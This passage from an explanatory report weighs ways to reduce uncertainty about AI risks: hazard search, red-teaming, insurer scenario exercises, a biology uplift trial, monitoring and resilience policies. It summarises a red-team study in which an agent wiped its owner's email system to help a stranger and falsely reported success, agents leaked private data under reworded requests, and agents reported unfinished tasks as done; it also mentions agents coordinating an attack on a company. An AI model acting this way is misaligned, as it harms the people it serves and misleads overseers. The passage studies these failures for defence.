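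Bradley and Steele favour a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another does better according to every probability in the set. Under this rule, a person may pay to avoid free evidence but never has to. This is less troubling, but still weaker than Good's guarantee. The argument for paying to know more assumes that the evidence does not settle how likely harm is, and Good's guarantee can fail under that same condition.

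In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow question the theorem more generally, arguing that it may be false. They advise making your act depend on the answer to a question, and argue that looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing that. Their advice fits the AI test, which was worthless at probabilities of 0.01 and 5 per cent because the company would have ignored the result.

### The weakest premise for unlisted risks

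When nobody has described the risk, some of the premises are easy to accept. A powerful new AI system may cause a grave harm that no one has identified, and the likelihood of such a harm is clearly indeterminate. The weakest premise is that an inquiry can reduce this indeterminacy before the decision must be made.

Developers can measure how well a test detects a listed danger. If they worry about models that write malware, they can train some models to write it and count how many the test catches. They have no such sample of unlisted dangers, so they cannot tell whether a test would catch 80 per cent of them or none.

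This greatly affects the test's value. Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance that a system has some unlisted danger, and the test again flags 10 per cent of safe systems. The test is worth about 3 if it catches 80 per cent of the dangerous systems, 1.5 if it catches half, and nothing if it catches fewer than about 20 per cent. A test that finds nothing can also do harm. The early experiments on natural gas found no explosions in the open air, and they made people more confident in a mistaken belief.

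An inquiry can still discover something that nobody was looking for. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff noticed that agents were leaving messages for one another. Observing what a system does, without a fixed list of dangers, is therefore more promising than testing for a particular harm. But nobody could have predicted how long such a discovery would take or how many others the staff would miss. Without those figures, deciding whether the cost of the inquiry is proportionate is also a matter of judgement.

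## What the investment consists of

Whether an inquiry can reduce indeterminacy depends on what information is missing. Measuring a known danger more precisely will rarely reveal a new one, and people who do discover a new danger seldom learn how probable it is. Governments and companies also need to notice when an assumption behind an earlier decision stops being true, and to have people who can start work when that happens. The table sorts precautionary investment by the problem it addresses.

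| Spending | Problem | Typical activities | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The list of hazards is incomplete | Horizon scanning, scenario exercises, open-ended adversarial testing, incident reports | New items for the list |
| Measurement | A hazard is on the list, but its probability or size is unclear | Capability evaluations, controlled trials, structured forecasting | A narrower range |
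| Monitoring | An assumption behind a decision may fail later | Early-warning indicators, precautionary monitoring | Time to change the decision |
| Standing capacity | Nobody has the skills or access to investigate at short notice | Public institutes, shared evidence reviews, outside evaluators inside companies | Faster and cheaper inquiries |

### Searching for hazards nobody has listed

Horizon scanning is probably the cheapest kind of search. A small team reads research papers, patents and news for early signs of developments that could matter in five or ten years, and asks specialists which developments deserve a closer look. This produces a long list of possibilities with little evidence for each.

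In incident reporting, staff who see something go wrong, or nearly go wrong, describe it in a standard form, and analysts look for kinds of failure they have not seen before. METR's collection of 44 incidents with AI agents is an early example. Reports are cheap to collect, and analysts need them for estimates like Good and Turing's, but a hazard enters the records only after it has caused some trouble.

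In adversarial testing, or "red-teaming", people act as attackers and try to make a system fail. Most tests of AI systems have a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so they detect only the failures their designers thought of. In an open-ended exercise, the testers get access to a system and can try to break it however they like.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise of this kind, in which twenty AI researchers tried to make six AI agents fail. Four of the agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, an email account and access to a chat server, and could run commands, keep notes between conversations and rewrite its own instructions. Each also had an "owner", the person it was supposed to work for.

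The exercise could not produce failure rates, and Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate any. They reasoned that one example can prove that a weakness exists, whereas proving that a system is safe takes evidence from many situations. They report eleven failures and five cases in which the expected failure did not occur.

In one case, a researcher gave a fictional password to Ash, an agent she did not own, and asked it to keep the secret, to see whether it would tell its owner. Ash did not disclose the password but revealed that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email. It had no tool for deleting a single message. After she repeatedly approved a more drastic option, Ash wiped its whole local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner had to reinstall the email software, and the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

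This shows what open-ended testing can add. The researcher was looking for a leak, and an ordinary leak test would have recorded that Ash protected the password. Instead, she found that Ash would wreck its owner's email to help a stranger and then wrongly report success.

Several other failures depended on how someone worded a request. An agent called Jarvis refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in an email, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. Another researcher persuaded Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. In an odder failure, an agent mistook its own earlier messages in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code to compare the two.

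The agents also resisted many attacks. They ignored malicious instructions hidden in images and in encoded text, and they refused to forge an email's sender address. Two agents correctly rejected a message claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. However, they checked by asking one of the supposedly stolen accounts, so a real impostor could have reassured them just as easily.

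Most of these failures were variants of hazards that specialists already knew. Researchers had described attacks through hidden instructions by 2023, for example. The agent that mistook itself for a twin is a better candidate for an unlisted hazard, since Shapira and colleagues say that such confusion arises only when agents share a channel.

The exercise does not show how much remains to be found. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one succeeded, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. The Good–Turing formula does not help, because Shapira and colleagues chose cases to illustrate different mechanisms and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Almost every kind of failure therefore appears once, and the formula would put the chance that the next failure is new at nearly 100 per cent. Humans also initiated most of the agents' actions,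 so we can learn little from the results about agents that work alone for weeks.

One finding in *Agents of Chaos*, which appeared in February 2026, looks more important after the attack on Hugging Face five months later. An agent called Doug warned another, Mira, without being instructed to, that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and the two agreed to be more cautious. Sharing a sensible warning is very different from 700 agents attacking a company, but a reader in February could already have asked what else agents might organise among themselves.

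The exercise took little staff time. If the twenty researchers had worked full-time for both weeks, they would have spent 40 person-weeks, or about 1,600 hours, and they probably spent less. Setting up the agents and writing the paper took further work. A company could spare the staff for such an exercise before every major release, although it would still have to decide what to do about the results.

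### Scenarios with insurers' estimates attached

Some possible disasters are too dangerous to stage, even in a laboratory, but people can still write stories about them, as military planners do in war games. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining such stories with the work of underwriters, who price risks for insurers.

The proposed investment is modeled on an exercise that American insurers already carry out. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the government gives insurers a detailed account of a hypothetical attack and asks what it would cost them. One scenario was a car bomb that spread radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta at eleven o'clock on a Tuesday morning. Insurers had to estimate property damage, losses from interrupted business and injured workers' claims.

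For AI, Carpenter and colleagues suggest a repeating process:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a non-profit organisation, writes a detailed story in which AI contributes to a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real events and update their estimates of those.
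4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and real events into an overall figure.
5. It publishes the story and the new figures.
6. It writes another story, and the process starts again.

Each round is supposed to identify an event nobody had imagined, and so help fill in the list of outcomes as well as the probabilities. A useful story also includes a turning point at which somebody could have prevented the disaster. In a story where a terrorist uses an AI model to plan an attack, the turning point might be when the company could have noticed the user's questions. Looking for turning points can suggest safeguards even if nobody trusts the probabilities.

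Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to be independent of the writers. Writers have a strong incentive to imagine something terrible, and an underwriter can reply that it is extremely unlikely. The process could therefore make people less anxious about some dangers and more anxious about others.

The mathematics behind the proposal is mostly simple. If a type of catastrophe happens on average λ times a year and costs ξ each time, the expected annual loss is λξ. Suppose an analyst who does not take part in the exercise would think of the catastrophe anyway with probability π. On average, she then underestimates the annual loss by

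(1 − π)λξ.

For a $10 billion disaster that happens once in 200 years, the expected loss λξ is $50 million a year. If she has a 20 per cent chance of thinking of the disaster unaided, her estimate of the annual loss is on average $40 million too low.

This shortfall is measured against the underwriters' estimate, which could be wrong. Suppose the underwriters think the disaster happens once in 20 years. They would put the expected loss at $500 million a year, which is $450 million too high. Someone who ignored the disaster would be only $50 million too low. Carpenter and colleagues discuss overanxious estimates and expect sceptical underwriters to correct them. But their claim that even biased speculation is better than none holds only if the probability estimates are reasonably good.

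The terrorism exercise does not show that they would be. Insurers were asked to estimate the losses from an attack that was assumed to have happened, and they know a lot about property values and medical bills. Estimating how often AI will cause a new kind of catastrophe is much harder.

The story's level of detail causes another difficulty. A bomb at a particular corner at a particular hour has a probability close to zero, so the underwriters have to decide what wider class of attack the story represents. Two underwriters could agree about everything in the story and still give very different probabilities if one was thinking of car bombs in Atlanta and the other of radiological attacks anywhere in the country.

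Carpenter and colleagues mention further limits. Their model treats disasters as independent, but several attacks may follow quickly once somebody finds a new method. The writers may also prefer stories that are dramatic or resemble past events, and some dangers will remain unimagined. The proposal is untested on AI, and its costs appear only as symbols, so nobody can calculate whether a round would be worth the money. Carpenter and colleagues suggest trying it to find out. A small trial would be sensible, especially if it collected loss estimates and turning points first and treated the probabilities as provisional.

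### Measuring hazards already on the list

Once researchers have named a hazard, they can try to measure it. In a capability evaluation, they give a model a set of tasks, such as finding security flaws or answering questions about viruses, and compare its score with those of people or earlier models. They can easily repeat the test for each new model. However, some models may behave differently when they are being tested. Even if a model behaves the same way, its score doesn't show how much harm people could do with the same abilities outside the test.

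Biology illustrates the problem. The best models have outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, which suggests they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. But laboratory work also requires manual skills that a written test does not measure. In an earlier RAND study, teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and using a language model made little difference to the quality of their plans. The teams only wrote plans, so the study did not show how novices would perform in a laboratory.

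*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on how much AI models help novices. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the tasks used a harmless virus.

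The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a ratio of 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The result is compatible with AI cutting novices' chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by about 2.6.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. This analysis suggests that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned it, so it deserves less weight. Other results point in the same direction. The AI group did better at growing cells, with a success rate of 68.8 per cent against 55.3, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the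 researchers tracked.

The table compares the result for the core tasks with what people had expected.

| | Assumed when planning the trial | Forecast by experts and superforecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the internet alone | 18.8% | 12.0% | 6.6% |
| Success with AI as well | 40.4% | 27.0% | 5.2% |
| Ratio | 2.1 | 2.25 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The trial removed much more indeterminacy about how hard the work is than about how much AI helps. If the forecasters had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded. Only four did, a shortfall far too large to attribute to chance. But the forecasters' ratio of 2.25 is inside the interval. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. An official who would demand new safeguards if AI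 doubled novices' chances could not make that decision from the main result alone.

A larger trial would narrow the interval, but slowly, because its width on a log scale shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. With four times as many people and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 0.43 to 1.44. That would rule out a doubling but not settle whether AI helps at all.

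Even the existing trial cost much more than the two weeks of *Agents of Chaos*. Its participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of about 22,600 paid hours. At an illustrative $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $450,000, or $1.8 million with four times as many people. The laboratory, materials and staff would cost extra.

The result is also hard to apply to a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, which made the work easier. But a determined attacker might persist for longer than eight weeks or be better at using AI. Participants in the AI group had only four hours of training with the models, and 40 per cent never uploaded a picture for the models to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

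The evidence is also dated. The trial ended in August 2025, the paper appeared almost six months later, and by October 2026 the models used were more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Better models could help novices more, but the manual skills that held participants back may remain just as difficult.

Structured forecasting is quicker and cheaper. Organisers write questions with clear answers, collect probabilities from many people, and score them once the answers are known. The forecasts give a baseline before anyone pays for a trial, and the scores show how much to trust later forecasts.

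Experts and superforecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests of mathematics and reading, but they overestimated how many novices would succeed in Hong's laboratory with AI's help. This may be because people underestimate what models can do and overestimate how much an untrained person gains from it. Two sets of questions are too few to establish this, but they are a reason not to correct every forecast about AI in the same direction.

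### Monitoring for assumptions that fail

A correct measurement can become misleading as the world changes. An early-warning indicator is something people can observe that should change before an important assumption fails. To set one up, they write down the assumption behind a decision, choose a sign that would appear early if that assumption were wrong, and set the level at which they will respond. They should also decide beforehand what the response will be.

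Suppose a government relaxes a safeguard because it believes that AI gives novices little help in a laboratory. In Hong's trial, the models often made mistakes in designing DNA and recommending materials, and most participants were inexperienced at getting help from them. The government could therefore track how often new models make such mistakes and how skilled ordinary users have become at using them. A large change in either would be a reason to repeat the trial before anyone is harmed. Sarma and colleagues suggest a threshold for the automation of AI research that works in the same way.

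Carpenter and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky's related proposal for "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to shut down its model if the model shows a certain dangerous ability. This reduces the temptation to explain away an unwelcome result, but only for dangers that somebody has described well enough to write into the commitment.

Precautionary monitoring is broader than watching for one listed sign. People record what a system does and investigate anything unusual. OpenAI's staff discovered the agents' messages this way. The cost comes from the investigations, since most unusual events turn out to be harmless.

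Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm the staff who review them. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, of which ten are dangerous, and a monitor flags 95 per cent of the dangerous tasks and 1 per cent of the others. It will produce about 1,000 false alarms a day and nine or ten real ones, so staff must examine more than 100 alarms for each dangerous task they find. If the company reduces false alarms to 0.01 per cent of harmless tasks, about half the alarms will be real. For a monitor that already catches most of the dangerous tasks, fewer false alarms may be worth more than slightly better detection.

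In *Agents of Chaos*, several agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not. A company that monitored only its agents' own reports would have recorded Ash's deletion of the secret as a success. A company therefore needs an independent record of what happened to the files, emails and network.

Monitoring does little good when nobody acts on it, as with the alert at OpenAI two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A more recent warning did lead to action. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, governments and companies took websites offline on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The operators knew which sites were affected and how to switch them off, but the right response to an unexplained message between agents is much less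 obvious.

### Standing capacity

Searches, trials and monitoring all need trained people with access to the systems. An organisation that has to recruit them after an alarm will respond slowly. METR's investigators, for example, had only six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. A permanent team inside the company could have become familiar with the records beforehand.

Access also determines which risks outsiders can study. Shapira and colleagues point out that an evaluator who cannot see an agent's files or tool use will miss some dangers, however skilled the evaluator is. Companies have reasons to withhold that access, and Carpenter and colleagues cite an economic model suggesting that regulators may find it harder to extract information as more companies enter the industry. An agreement to admit evaluators can therefore be worth more than a larger grant to researchers without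 access.

Public institutes can keep such teams together between emergencies. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before their release and funds outside research. Shared evidence reviews, such as the International AI Safety Report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, collect research for many governments at once, so that governments don't each have to pay for their own. Reviewers discover few new hazards and measure nothing themselves, but they can prevent the kind of black swan that someone else already knew about.

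Carpenter and colleagues expect each scenario exercise to cost less as an institute gains experience, and they warn that closing an institute could destroy expertise that would be hard to rebuild. Laboratory trials would probably get cheaper too, since an organisation that kept its laboratory, ethics procedures and trained staff could repeat Hong's study more quickly with newer models.

The economic argument for public funding is that once one company pays for a convincing new scenario, its competitors can use it for free, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay. This argument is strongest for search and shared reviews. It is weaker for monitoring a company's own agents, because the company gains directly from preventing accidents and can reasonably bear the cost.

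### What governments and companies spend

Britain has recently increased its spending on this work. In a package that HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced on 24 October, the AI Security Institute receives an additional £120 million. The Straits Times gives no period for the money, so it is not an annual budget. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists other items that reduce indeterminacy at least in part:

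| Recipient | Amount | Main kind of spending |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Standing capacity and measurement |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Monitoring, at least in part |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigating and responding to incidents with rogue AI agents |

The labels in the right-hand column are approximate. Some of the money for dealing with rogue agents will pay for responding to incidents rather than learning from them. The Straits Times reports £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, presumably part of the larger biosecurity initiative, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. For comparison, the same Budget gives an extra £140 million to the Sovereign AI Unit, which helps British AI companies grow.

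Grants for outside researchers are smaller. In March 2025, the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for AI security research. The institute's Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI behave as people intend, has more than £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of it.

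Philanthropists and industry also pay for individual studies. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, supported Hong's trial. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, and the researchers consulted them about the design but kept control of it. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund supported Carpenter's work on *Dark Speculation*. Such funders can pay for unusual projects quickly. But when AI companies pay for research into the dangers of their own products, it is especially important that the researchers decide how to run the study and what to publish. Hong and colleagues' trial is easier to trust because they registered their plan in advance and kept the staff who assessed the results from knowing who had used AI.

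These sums are tiny compared with the industry's investment. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on data centres, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). At $1.35 to the pound, the institute's extra £120 million is about $162 million, or $1 for every $4,500 the companies planned to spend. The three items in the table total £325 million, or about $440 million, which is $1 for every $1,650.

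The world may spend far too little on understanding AI's dangers, but this comparison doesn't prove it. It sets three items from one country's Budget against the worldwide plans of four companies, and leaves out what other governments, philanthropists and the companies themselves spend on safety. The two kinds of spending also buy different things. A data centre needs land, chips and electricity, while twenty researchers with six agents can discover a new failure in two weeks, so adequate spending on safety research could be much smaller than spending on data centres.

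The case for more funding depends on how much the next million would achieve. Another open-ended exercise looks worthwhile if it takes 1,600 hours of work, and a second laboratory trial might be too if it used current models and enough people. But if too few skilled people are available or companies refuse researchers access, doubling a budget will not double the number of hazards they find.

The ratio does show that the industry could easily afford the direct costs of much more research, but delay also costs money. If companies could earn 5 per cent a year on $725 billion of equipment, leaving all of it idle would cost them about $99 million a day, and in less than two days they would lose more than the institute's extra £120 million. No realistic inquiry would stop every data centre, and testing one model delays only a small part of the business. Even so, when a powerful system is ready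 for release, waiting months for an answer may cost far more than the research itself.

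## Preparing for surprises instead of predicting them

Governments and companies could spend money on making society less fragile instead of on learning more about AI risks. A hospital with its own generator can keep working through a power cut whether a storm or a hacker caused it. If preparations like this worked against most dangers from AI, there would be much less reason to pay to find out what those dangers are.

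### Taleb's advice

Taleb's 2008 essay *The Fourth Quadrant* maps where statistics works well and where it is unreliable. The danger zone covers complicated gains and losses in Extremistan, where one event can outweigh all the others. People who know where this zone is can adopt rules for acting there without forecasting what will happen. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, quotes some of Taleb's rules, such as avoiding the prediction of remote payoffs and learning to "love redundancy". For example, a company that keeps some trained staff instead of replacing them all with one AI model spends more in normal years but can still operate when the model fails.

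Taleb also thinks that prediction can do harm. According to the NC State ERM Initiative's *The Six Mistakes Executives Make in Risk Management*, his 2009 article with Daniel Goldstein and Mark Spitznagel listed trying to manage risk by predicting extreme events as the first of six common mistakes. In his testimony to Congress, *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects of the Office* (House Financial Services Committee), he warned that any prediction of risk tends to make people take more of it. This is a good reason to distrust reassuring risk estimates, but a weaker objection to searching for new hazards, because people who discover a hazard usually become more careful.

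### Precaution against ruin

Redundancy doesn't help someone who has lost everything, so Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, propose a strict rule for activities that could cause *ruin*, a loss from which a whole system cannot recover. A gambler who loses all his money, for example, can't keep betting to win it back. Human extinction would be ruin for everyone. For smaller harms, they recommend ordinary risk management, weighing costs against benefits.

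They sort activities by how far the harm can spread and by whether the tails are "thin", as in Mediocristan, or "fat", as in Extremistan:

| | Harm stays local | Harm can spread through the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | Apply the precautionary principle |

One argument for the strict rule is that small risks add up when people keep taking them, as in the earlier example of 100 AI systems that each seemed too safe to investigate. If an activity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin each time, the chance of ruin after 10,000 repetitions is 63 per cent. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it. That follows only if the risk does not shrink quickly. If it halved each time, the total risk would never exceed 2 in 10,000. AI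 companies might reduce the risk in this way by learning from each system, or increase it by making each system more powerful.

The other argument is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and any probability of it above zero outweighs every finite benefit. But this makes all dangerous options look equally bad. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity, and would remove a 1 in 500 chance that a pandemic does so. The expected loss is infinite with or without the system, yet using it is clearly safer. It would be better to choose the option with the lowest probability of ruin.

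Their point about scepticism is stronger. When ruin is possible, doubt about a scientific model is a reason for more caution, though people often cite it as a reason to carry on as before. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a million, and an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the model is wrong and the real figure is 1 in 1,000. Her overall estimate should then be about 1 in 2,000, or 500 times the model's figure.

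Taleb and colleagues also claim that scientists can tell whether a risk is systemic from how the parts of a system are connected, "without determining the specifics". They would leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary risk management, because an accident would stay fairly local. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread and cross-breed with wild plants. The Parrott Lab, a plant-science group at the University of Georgia, objects that their argument about these crops "totally ignores biological realities". Whoever is right, judging whether harm can spread through a system requires knowing a good deal about it.

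The same test would sort AI systems by how connected they are. A diagnostic program in one clinic can harm only that clinic's patients, while a model that most of the world's banks use could do systemic harm. Taleb and colleagues would make the company prove with near-certainty that a system of the second kind was safe, which would take a great deal of research before release. They also doubt that controlled experiments can reveal every consequence in a complex system, so for some technologies no amount of research would be enough.

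### Kolt's algorithmic preparedness

Noam Kolt rejects the precautionary principle because it neglects what people lose by not using a technology. Government action can also backfire, as some pandemic lockdowns did when they kept patients away from health care. Instead, Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, proposes five principles of "algorithmic preparedness":

1. *Anticipation.* Regulators should try to foresee and reduce large-scale harm to society, as well as harm to individual consumers. They need up-to-date information, which they could get by testing the best systems, requiring companies to disclose their own audits, and protecting whistleblowers.
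2. *Diversification.* They should use several different safeguards that are unlikely to fail together. These could apply to chip makers, AI developers and the businesses that use AI, with more than one regulator in charge.
3. *Scalability.* Regulation should keep working as AI systems become more numerous and complex. People cannot check millions of fast decisions by hand, so regulators should invest in automated ways of auditing them.
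4. *Experimentation.* Regulators should keep trying new methods and measuring the results. For example, they could pay people to find flaws in AI systems, vary the reward at random, and plant some flaws to see whether anyone finds them.
5. *Recalibrating risk.* When regulators compare costs and benefits, they should give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

Using different kinds of safeguards helps even against dangers that nobody has identified. If three safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time. If they share a weakness that makes them always fail together, the figure is 10 per cent, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. Regulators rarely know how independent the failures are, but they can at least avoid obvious common causes of failure, such as using an AI model to audit copies of itself.

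The first principle is a form of precautionary investment, so Kolt does try to reduce the ignorance. He is trying to escape a dilemma that David Collingridge described. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but cannot predict its effects. By the time they know the effects, society relies on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive.

For the fifth principle, he draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who recommends maximin in some cases where nobody can assign probabilities. But maximin cannot take account of outcomes that nobody has listed. The phrase "greater weight" also does not specify how much greater, and that amount could decide whether a regulation passes.

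Kolt uses "black swan" broadly, for "catastrophic tail events" in general. His examples include Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and the COVID-19 pandemic, though many people had warned of a pandemic. His AI examples, such as criminals using drug-discovery software to design chemical weapons, are also foreseeable, since he describes them himself. In the stricter terminology these are grey swans, and governments can prepare for each of them specifically. If his principles worked against such events, that would be only weak evidence that they work against events nobody has imagined.

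### Antifragile AI safety

Taleb coined the word "antifragile" for things that improve when shocks hit them. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, want AI safety researchers to adopt the idea. A robust system keeps working under disturbances its designers expected, and a resilient one returns to its earlier state after a shock. An antifragile system learns from the shock and can handle a wider range of situations afterwards.

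They build on the model in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, in which people plan with a distorted picture of the world. Let V(π) be the real value of a plan π, let π* be the best plan, and let π†ₜ be the plan that looks best given what the AI community believes at time t. The "robustness gap" is

Δ(t) = V(π*) − V(π†ₜ).

Roughly, a system is antifragile if the average gap falls as the community updates its beliefs, and fragile if it rises. If the first four gaps are 10, 8, 6 and 4, the running average falls from 10 to 7. But a fifth gap of 20 raises it to 9.6, so a system can look antifragile until an important event produces a large gap.

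The gap is also hard to measure, because nobody knows the best plan for the real world. Jin and Lee allow researchers to use the best model they can build as a substitute. This makes it possible to calculate the gap, but the result leaves out any danger the model omits.

Jin and Lee recommend repeated stress tests in simulations or small trials, where failures are recoverable, along with monitoring after release and a shared public record of vulnerabilities. They also want researchers to keep the traditional safeguards. These measures are sensible, and their stated aim is to shrink the set of unknown or underrated scenarios over time. Antifragility is therefore another way to reduce indeterminacy, by learning from small failures. Jin and Lee concede that avoiding every rare failure is unrealistic and that designing antifragile methods for high-stakes AI is an open problem.

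### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make resilience the centre of AI policy. They also wrote the essay that compared estimates of extinction from AI with a forecast of aliens landing. They expect AI to spread gradually and remain under human control, and they doubt scenarios in which a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, escapes that control.

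They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI does enormous harm by pursuing the wrong goals, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help to show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The comparison makes AI research look better able to resolve uncertainty than it is, because astronomers had a precise theory of how asteroids move, and nobody has one for how future AI systems will behave.

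Narayanan and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. They want governments to fund research on how criminals actually use AI, monitor its use and failures, and tell researchers what kinds of evidence would be useful. They also want officials to consider what people will learn from any AI policy when assessing it. For instance, releasing a model's parameters lets outsiders study it, while keeping them private makes its use easier to monitor.

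Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" to mean acting before harm occurs so that it does less damage. They think most of their proposals would be useful whatever happens with AI. These include a free press, technical experts in government, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Other proposals are a gamble. Making powerful models widely available, for example, would prevent a few companies from controlling them and help people defend themselves against attacks, but it could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

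For the same reason, they oppose "nonproliferation", or limiting who can obtain powerful AI. If many businesses depend on a few models, one flaw can expose them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. But if a government later decides to limit access, it cannot recall models that people have already copied.

The weakest part of their case is the claim that organisations will catch dangerous systems early. They argue that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence against this, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents misbehave in tests and continued testing until the agents attacked the company. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan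 admit that the transition to AI will not be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They also explain that governments neglect resilience because it requires many agencies to cooperate and spend money, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

### Robust decision-making

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions prove wrong. Robust decision-making is a systematic way to look for such policies. Analysts test each plan in many possible futures and look for a plan that does acceptably well in all of them, rather than the best plan for the most likely future.

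One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. A cautious planner picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The table gives each plan's result, with its regret in brackets.

| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Largest regret over three futures | Unlisted future 4 | Largest regret over all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
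| A | 10 (0) | 0 (5) | −20 (18) | 18 | 0 (0) | 18 |
| B | 6 (4) | 5 (0) | −2 (0) | 4 | −40 (40) | 40 |
| C | 8 (2) | −5 (10) | −30 (28) | 28 | −10 (10) | 28 |

A plan that is robust over the listed futures may not be robust to an unlisted one. With three futures on the list, B is the obvious choice because it is never more than 4 worse than the best plan, and the planner needs no probabilities to see this. But suppose plan B runs every public service on one well-tested AI model, and in the fourth future that model has a hidden flaw. B then has the largest regret of the three plans, and A becomes the best choice. Maximin also switches from B to A, because B's worst result drops from −2 to −40.

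Adding every future that anyone can imagine doesn't solve the problem either, because the regret rule ignores how likely each future is. If the first three futures are equally likely, B has a higher expected value than A unless the fourth is more than about 14 per cent likely. Including a far-fetched future could therefore lead the planner to give up a good plan.

Analysts can test a plan in thousands of simulated futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and revise it. This can reveal combinations of events that nobody had considered, but only if somebody included the individual factors in the model.

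Another approach is to choose plans that are easy to change. LawAI, a research organisation, argues that governments should focus on keeping their options open, because transformative AI may arrive within ten years and its capabilities, benefits and risks are very uncertain. Suppose the government in the table could abandon plan B soon after the flaw appeared and lose only 10 instead of 40. B's largest regret would then be 10, which would make B the best plan again. The government could do this without having predicted the flaw, as long as it noticed the flaw in time.

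### How much foresight resilience needs

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, use a formula from disaster studies that helps to explain why people can prepare for a danger they have not identified:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is an external source of danger, such as a virus. Vulnerability is a weakness that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the extent to which the hazard can reach that weakness. Reducing vulnerability or exposure lowers the risk even if nobody can do anything about the hazard. Liu and colleagues argue that researchers have focused too much on hazards, and that several smaller problems could combine to cause a collapse.

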